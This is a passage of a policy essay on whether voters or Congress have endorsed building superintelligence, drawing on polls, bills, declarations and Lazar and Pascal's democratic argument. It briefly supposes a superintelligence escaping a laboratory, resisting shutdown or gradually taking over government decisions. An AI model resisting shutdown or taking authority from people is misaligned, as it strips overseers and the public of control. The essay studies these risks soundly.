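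Individual candidates did take positions on AI, mostly on narrower matters. To see which positions might help them, Toscano and Stone ran an experiment in their survey of almost 6,200 people. Most respondents lived in six states with important upcoming elections or robust AI laws. Each respondent heard about one candidate, whose party and position were assigned at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for data centers' power supplies.

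Making companies liable for harm to children was popular with voters in both parties. Limiting the states' power was a risk for Republicans, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor at predicting how they will vote, though the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly reliable. A candidate could take any of the three positions without having a view on superintelligence, so a senator who won on child safety could reasonably claim voters' support only on that issue.

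The most direct votes were on data centers. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict their construction, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents of data centers talk mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so these votes don't necessarily show opposition to superintelligence, even though training the largest models takes enormous data centers. In *Views of AI and data centers*, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) found that the most appealing approach to building more data centers was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. Someone who wants superintelligence may still oppose a data center near their home. A local ban also does little to stop anyone from training a model, because a company that loses a vote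 in one county can build in the next.

The Harwood result proves just as little for the other side, because a town can welcome a data center for the jobs and tax revenue while most of its residents fear what AI might become.

However, voters don't treat data centers and the rules for AI as entirely separate issues. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a local ban and data centers with no special rules for AI, 57 percent chose the ban. When the second option instead included guardrails on the data centers' AI systems, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. The guardrails combined protection against extreme risks with transparency rules and retraining for workers, so the result doesn't show which of these people cared about. Some of the voters who rejected data centers in November may have been objecting to unregulated AI, but the ballot results don't show how many.

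### Opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Many people in these polls had probably never thought about superintelligence until a pollster described it to them. People often give opinions on subjects they haven't thought about. When researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, roughly a third of respondents gave an opinion.

Superintelligence is a real proposal, and the better polls define it, but the definition can influence the answers. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits, and majorities agreed that solving major scientific problems and creating abundance were good reasons to build it. The description was fairly balanced, but an equally fair alternative might have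 changed the results by several points.

The choice of alternatives can move the results by much more. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report either that most voters would choose a ban or that only about a fifth would. The institute's interpretation, that people were mainly rejecting a lack of rules, seems right.

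This is a problem for opponents of superintelligence who want to say that the public has already rejected it. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the Bryson Gillette poll, saw in the results "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously. Kelley's version of the mandate theory requires voters' views to be stable, and one survey can't show that they are. Other polls also show a general wish for caution, but they don't show support for a complete halt. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans in September 2026 wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

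People may worry more about others using AI to do harm than about superintelligence. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but a computer scientist at the university said that people were much more worried about its misuse.

Supporters of the leadership argument can't dismiss the 64 percent opposition to superintelligence as unreliable and still rely on the 72 percent support for leadership, because "world leader in AI" is also an unfamiliar idea and can mean several things. In Pew Research Center's survey, a third of Americans weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead, and three times as many put China ahead as put America ahead. Some of the people who told RAND that leadership was critical may have been thinking of jobs, or simply of winning.

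Weak opinions are a bigger problem for the argument from leadership, though, because it has to show that the public approves of superintelligence, and people with no settled view haven't approved of it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 16 percent were content with development on current terms, and adding everyone who gave ambiguous answers would raise that to only 32 percent. The polls could therefore be off by a good deal and it would still be true that the public hasn't approved.

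It's also unclear whether people would become more favorable if they knew more. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 79 percent of high scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But 46 percent of people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, so the high scorers and the self-described experts are evidently rather different people. RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. A better-informed public might, like the present one, want both to lead and to be careful.

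The AI Policy Institute found almost no gap between Republicans and Democrats in June 2026, before Trump renamed AI and began to champion it under the new name. Opinions on new subjects often change once party leaders take sides, so pollsters may soon find a wider gap.

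## What an explicit decision on superintelligence would look like

Neither American voters nor Congress has ever voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Officials could word such a vote, since several public bodies have already referred to AGI or superintelligence by name, and a few have said whether they want it.

### American texts that name the goal

The clearest endorsement came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. In November 2024 its members urged Congress to fund a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for AI companies and priority for the project's supplies. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of that definition describes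 superintelligence, so the commissioners seem to have endorsed both.

Congress chose to study AGI instead. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the defense secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". According to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the committee would examine which technologies might lead to AGI, how the military could use it and how far adversaries had progressed. It would also write a strategy for adopting AGI and publish a report by January 31, 2027. Congress put a version of this into the defense authorization act for 2026, under the vaguer name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A plan for adopting AGI assumes that somebody will build it, and the officials who write the plan may come to want AGI, though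 militaries also plan for things they don't want to happen.

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would restrict the most advanced systems without banning them. Developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. Because this requirement applies to deployment, it wouldn't stop a company from building a superintelligence in its own laboratory. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists one cosponsor from each party for the bill.

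Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further in September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

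Supporting a ban on superintelligence may mean opposing AGI as well. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" that ability across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI by most definitions, and some of the best models of 2026 arguably already match people in this way. A voter who fears superintelligence but would welcome AGI has reason to read the definition before supporting the bill.

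### What other governments have put in writing

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading committee, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against its risks. English translations often use "artificial general intelligence" for the phrase, but it can equally mean general-purpose AI. A month later Beijing's city government used it in the title of a set of measures that dealt largely with computing power, training data and large language models, all of which already existed. The Politburo may therefore have endorsed either AGI or just better chatbots. South Korea's science ministry was clearer in early 2025, when it proposed a research program on AGI and used the English abbreviation. That proposal endorses AGI, though not necessarily anything beyond it.

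In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

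The leaders took no position on superintelligence and did not use that term or "AGI". A superintelligence that people could reliably control would meet their main demand. Yet the Future of Life Institute responded to that week's events at the United Nations under a headline about world leaders calling "to rein in superintelligence race". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), which is that response, also demands licensing and a halt to AI that improves itself, which is more than the leaders had asked for. Opponents of superintelligence who cite the leaders' signatures as support for a ban make the same mistake as companies that cite "AI dominance" as support for AGI.

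The other side could misuse the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) in the same way. In its opening sentence, from November, the governments affirm a common responsibility in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available. They do want advanced AI to be built, but "advanced", like "frontier", only compares a system with others of its time.

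### Whether democracies should allow the aim

Most of these officials assumed that companies would keep trying to build AGI. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether "the very pursuit of AGI" is an aim that democracies should allow. Lazar, a philosopher, was then at the Australian National University, and Pascal had worked on AI and democracy in Biden's White House until mid-2023.

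Lazar and Pascal start from the idea that in a democracy people govern together as equals. They define AGI as a machine at least as good as the median person at every cognitive task, and argue that it could disrupt economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention. They say its arrival isn't inevitable, so building it is a choice. A few people at a few companies now make that choice, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They consider guardrails on how companies build AGI necessary but not sufficient, because guardrails don't address whether the public wants it at all. They want a democratic "greenlight" before AGI is built.

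Some AI companies have invited the public to comment on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but deny that it amounts to democratic control, because the companies decide what people may comment on. They think that if a democratic public chose to build AGI, the only reliable path would include a large public research program alongside the private ones, since investors would otherwise set the agenda.

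Their conclusion isn't as self-evident as they suggest. The contraceptive pill and the shipping container also changed nearly everyone's life, and few people think their inventors needed a public vote first. Human cloning, their example of a technology that society has held back, is also an awkward one. The House of Representatives passed bans on it in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. Cloning a person has stayed off limits in the United States because of state laws, regulators' warnings and general disgust, and there was never much money in it. Superintelligence has enormous sums behind it, so disgust probably wouldn't be enough to hold it back.

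A much larger group has since proposed conditions for the greenlight. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 names.

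The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description fits the condition about scientific consensus, but the call also requires public buy-in. If engineers proved that superintelligence was safe and most people still didn't want it, the signatories would keep the prohibition. The phrase "not lifted before" also means that nobody would have to lift the prohibition once both conditions were met.

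The signatories don't say who would judge the scientific consensus or how to measure buy-in. But they define superintelligence strictly. The paragraph above the statement, reproduced by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Unlike Sanders and Casar's wording, this definition doesn't cover AGI.

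### What an endorsement would need

An endorsement of superintelligence would have to define it as well as name it, because the Politburo's phrase and Trump's "Super Intelligence" both show that a name alone isn't enough.

Whoever endorsed building superintelligence would also have to be told the risks, for the same reason that a surgeon has to tell a patient the risks of an operation. AI developers have already described some of these risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the United Nations in September 2026 that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

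The choice would need real alternatives. Trump's followers could pick "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", but they couldn't keep "artificial intelligence". A vote between American and Chinese superintelligence would also leave out an option if a joint halt were possible. The options should at least include banning superintelligence, waiting until someone can show that it is safe, and going ahead now.

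A body with the authority to decide for the public would have to make the choice. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept power as rightful when they recognize the institution that holds it, can follow its reasons, and can get a "credible second look" at its decisions. He is writing about AI systems that already rank speech and screen job applicants, but a decision to build superintelligence would face the same doubts about legitimacy. On his account, a company cannot gain public authorization just by improving its procedures. In the United States the obvious body is Congress, and the major questions doctrine also supports leaving the decision to Congress.

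Abiri's second look is the hardest condition to meet. Repealing a law would not restore control over a superintelligence that had escaped it, so the opportunity to reverse the decision would have to come before the machine existed, perhaps through a new vote at each stage of the work. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would help a little. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But a superintelligence might be able to resist being shut off, which is the case people worry about most.

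Of these conditions, only a named goal and a body with authority are required for a text to endorse superintelligence. A one-line law from Congress making superintelligence a national goal would be an endorsement even if it didn't mention risks or alternatives, because legislatures often approve things they haven't considered carefully. The other conditions affect how well an endorsement withstands the objection that nobody understood what they were approving.

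The table applies the conditions to Executive Order 14179 and to the bill from Sanders and Casar, as if Congress had passed it. The bill would decide against superintelligence, but a decision either way should meet the same conditions.

| Condition | Order 14179 (January 2025) | Sanders and Casar's bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Named goal | No. The goal is "global AI dominance" | Yes, although the definition also covers AGI |
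| Stated risks | No. The order mentions only bias | Yes, including disempowerment of humanity, weapons design and deception |
| Real alternatives | No | Partly. Other advanced AI could resume after a pause, but members would vote on one plan |
| Body with authority | Partly. The president can direct agencies, but Congress had no vote | Yes |
| Possibility of reversal | Yes, by any later president | Yes, by any later Congress |

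The order does badly because Trump wasn't trying to decide about superintelligence when he signed it, which is a good reason not to cite it as if he had. The bill does well, but the "yes" in its last row is a little generous. A later Congress could lift the ban, but if a foreign rival had overtaken American companies by then, lifting it wouldn't be enough to restore their lead.

Congress could pass a law declaring that the United States intends to build AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. In that law, Congress could record the estimates it had heard of the risk of catastrophe, explain why it had rejected a treaty and a delay, and require another vote before any company let a model design its successor. A company that built superintelligence under such a law could truthfully say that the country had chosen to build it.

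The defeat of a ban would not have the same effect. Fortune reported that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If members voted it down, some company would probably describe the result as approval, but it would be permission at most. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China to end the race, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A senator who agreed with the Alliance could vote against the bill and still fear superintelligence.

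### Nobody voted for the internet

A defender of the companies can object that no important technology has ever passed this test. Congress paid for parts of the early internet, but it never decided whether Americans should shop, date and argue about politics online. It couldn't have, because in the 1970s hardly anyone knew that they would. The same is true of the printing press and the personal computer. In a free society, people may investigate what they like unless a law forbids it, and whoever wants to forbid it has to give a reason.

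There are good reasons for this arrangement. People are poor judges of things they haven't seen. Many Americans disapproved of in vitro fertilization before the first birth in 1978, and many changed their minds after healthy children were born. If research needed prior approval, majorities could block whatever offended them, and established companies could lobby against inventors who threatened their business. Democracy also doesn't require a vote on each project, because legislators write the general rules and voters can replace the legislators. On this view, a company that obeys those rules needs no further democratic approval to try to build AGI, just as it would need none to open a restaurant.

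The objection counts against Lazar and Pascal's view that companies should wait for approval. But it doesn't support the argument from leadership, because showing that companies don't need approval doesn't show that they have it.

The reply is that freedom of research has never included the freedom to put other people's lives at risk. A scientist who wants to test a drug on volunteers needs their consent and usually an ethics board's approval, and people may not enrich uranium at home. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* asks readers to imagine a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America. We would expect the police to intervene, and we wouldn't accept the defense that nobody had voted for the internet either.

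The comparison depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Truthdig overstates Amodei's view when it reports that he sees a 25 percent chance of his technology killing everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) gives his estimate as 10 to 25 percent, for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Such a catastrophe could leave many survivors, but no government would let a fertilizer company take a 10 to 25 percent chance of causing one.

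Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also separate harms that humanity could probably survive, such as mass unemployment or large cyberattacks, from a loss of control that might be permanent. The internet is a bad precedent for a permanent loss of control. Legislators could wait to see what went wrong online before passing laws about privacy or fraud, and they are still passing them. If a superintelligence permanently took power from people, legislators could not correct the mistake.

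Some of the people doing the research no longer treat it as ordinary research either. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

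### What the reply leaves in dispute

Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had appeared at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most gave a lower figure, but Scher and colleagues point out that regulators already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and threaten far fewer lives. By that standard, the reply could hold even if the true chance were well below 1 percent.

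Deciding which research a rule against superintelligence should cover is harder. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would restrict research on algorithms too, because better algorithms would let people get around a limit on computing.

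The free-research objection regains some force here. A rule aimed at a machine that doesn't exist would stop companies from repeating work they had already done, and would prohibit some ordinary-looking computer science. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They say bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and they list the drawbacks of their own, including lost benefits, openings for authoritarian abuse and the end of America's technological lead in AI, but they think racing would be worse. A politician who has promised to keep that lead would have to break that promise to sign their treaty, which is another reason to put the choice to a vote.

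Waiting could also do serious harm. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a later overview of his research group's work, Lazar writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism might come to dominate the world, but also that AI may be "our best hope" of escaping the crises now afflicting democratic institutions. He can hold that view and still want a greenlight vote, but it makes the right answer to that vote much less obvious.

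An explicit decision also raises the question of who should vote. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would endanger people in Kenya, whose president signed the September call for control but whose citizens don't elect Congress. A decision by Congress would settle what Americans had approved, but wouldn't show that anyone else had agreed to the risk. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

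### Building the machine and letting it decide

Even if Congress passed a law in favor of superintelligence and met every condition, it would have approved building the machine but not giving it authority over people. In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about giving it that authority.

In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, that if machines make fewer fatal mistakes than people, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay,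 he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". But Mills noted that he had named many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan and now works for OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, although not everyone there welcomes it.

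Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays in which he had defended democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks on the topic, so presumably he cited only the passages that supported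 him.

Whichever description of Amodei's views is fairer, all three executives run companies or laboratories that are trying to build very powerful AI, and all three say that people should stay in charge of society. A voter could agree with them on both points. If someone later claimed that by approving of superintelligence she had accepted rule by machines, they would be overstating what she approved, just as the argument from leadership overstates what support for AI dominance covers.

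It may be hard, however, to let a machine complete tasks without letting it govern. Lazar and Pascal warned in 2024 that a machine better than people at most tasks will probably be better at the tasks of government too, so officials will be tempted to let it enforce rules, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. This could happen without the machine rebelling, and there may be no single moment when anyone decides to give up power. They add that people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention, so officials could keep a formal right to overrule the machine long after they had stopped using it.

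A legislature that approved superintelligence would have to say separately which decisions must stay with people and who would check that people were still making them.
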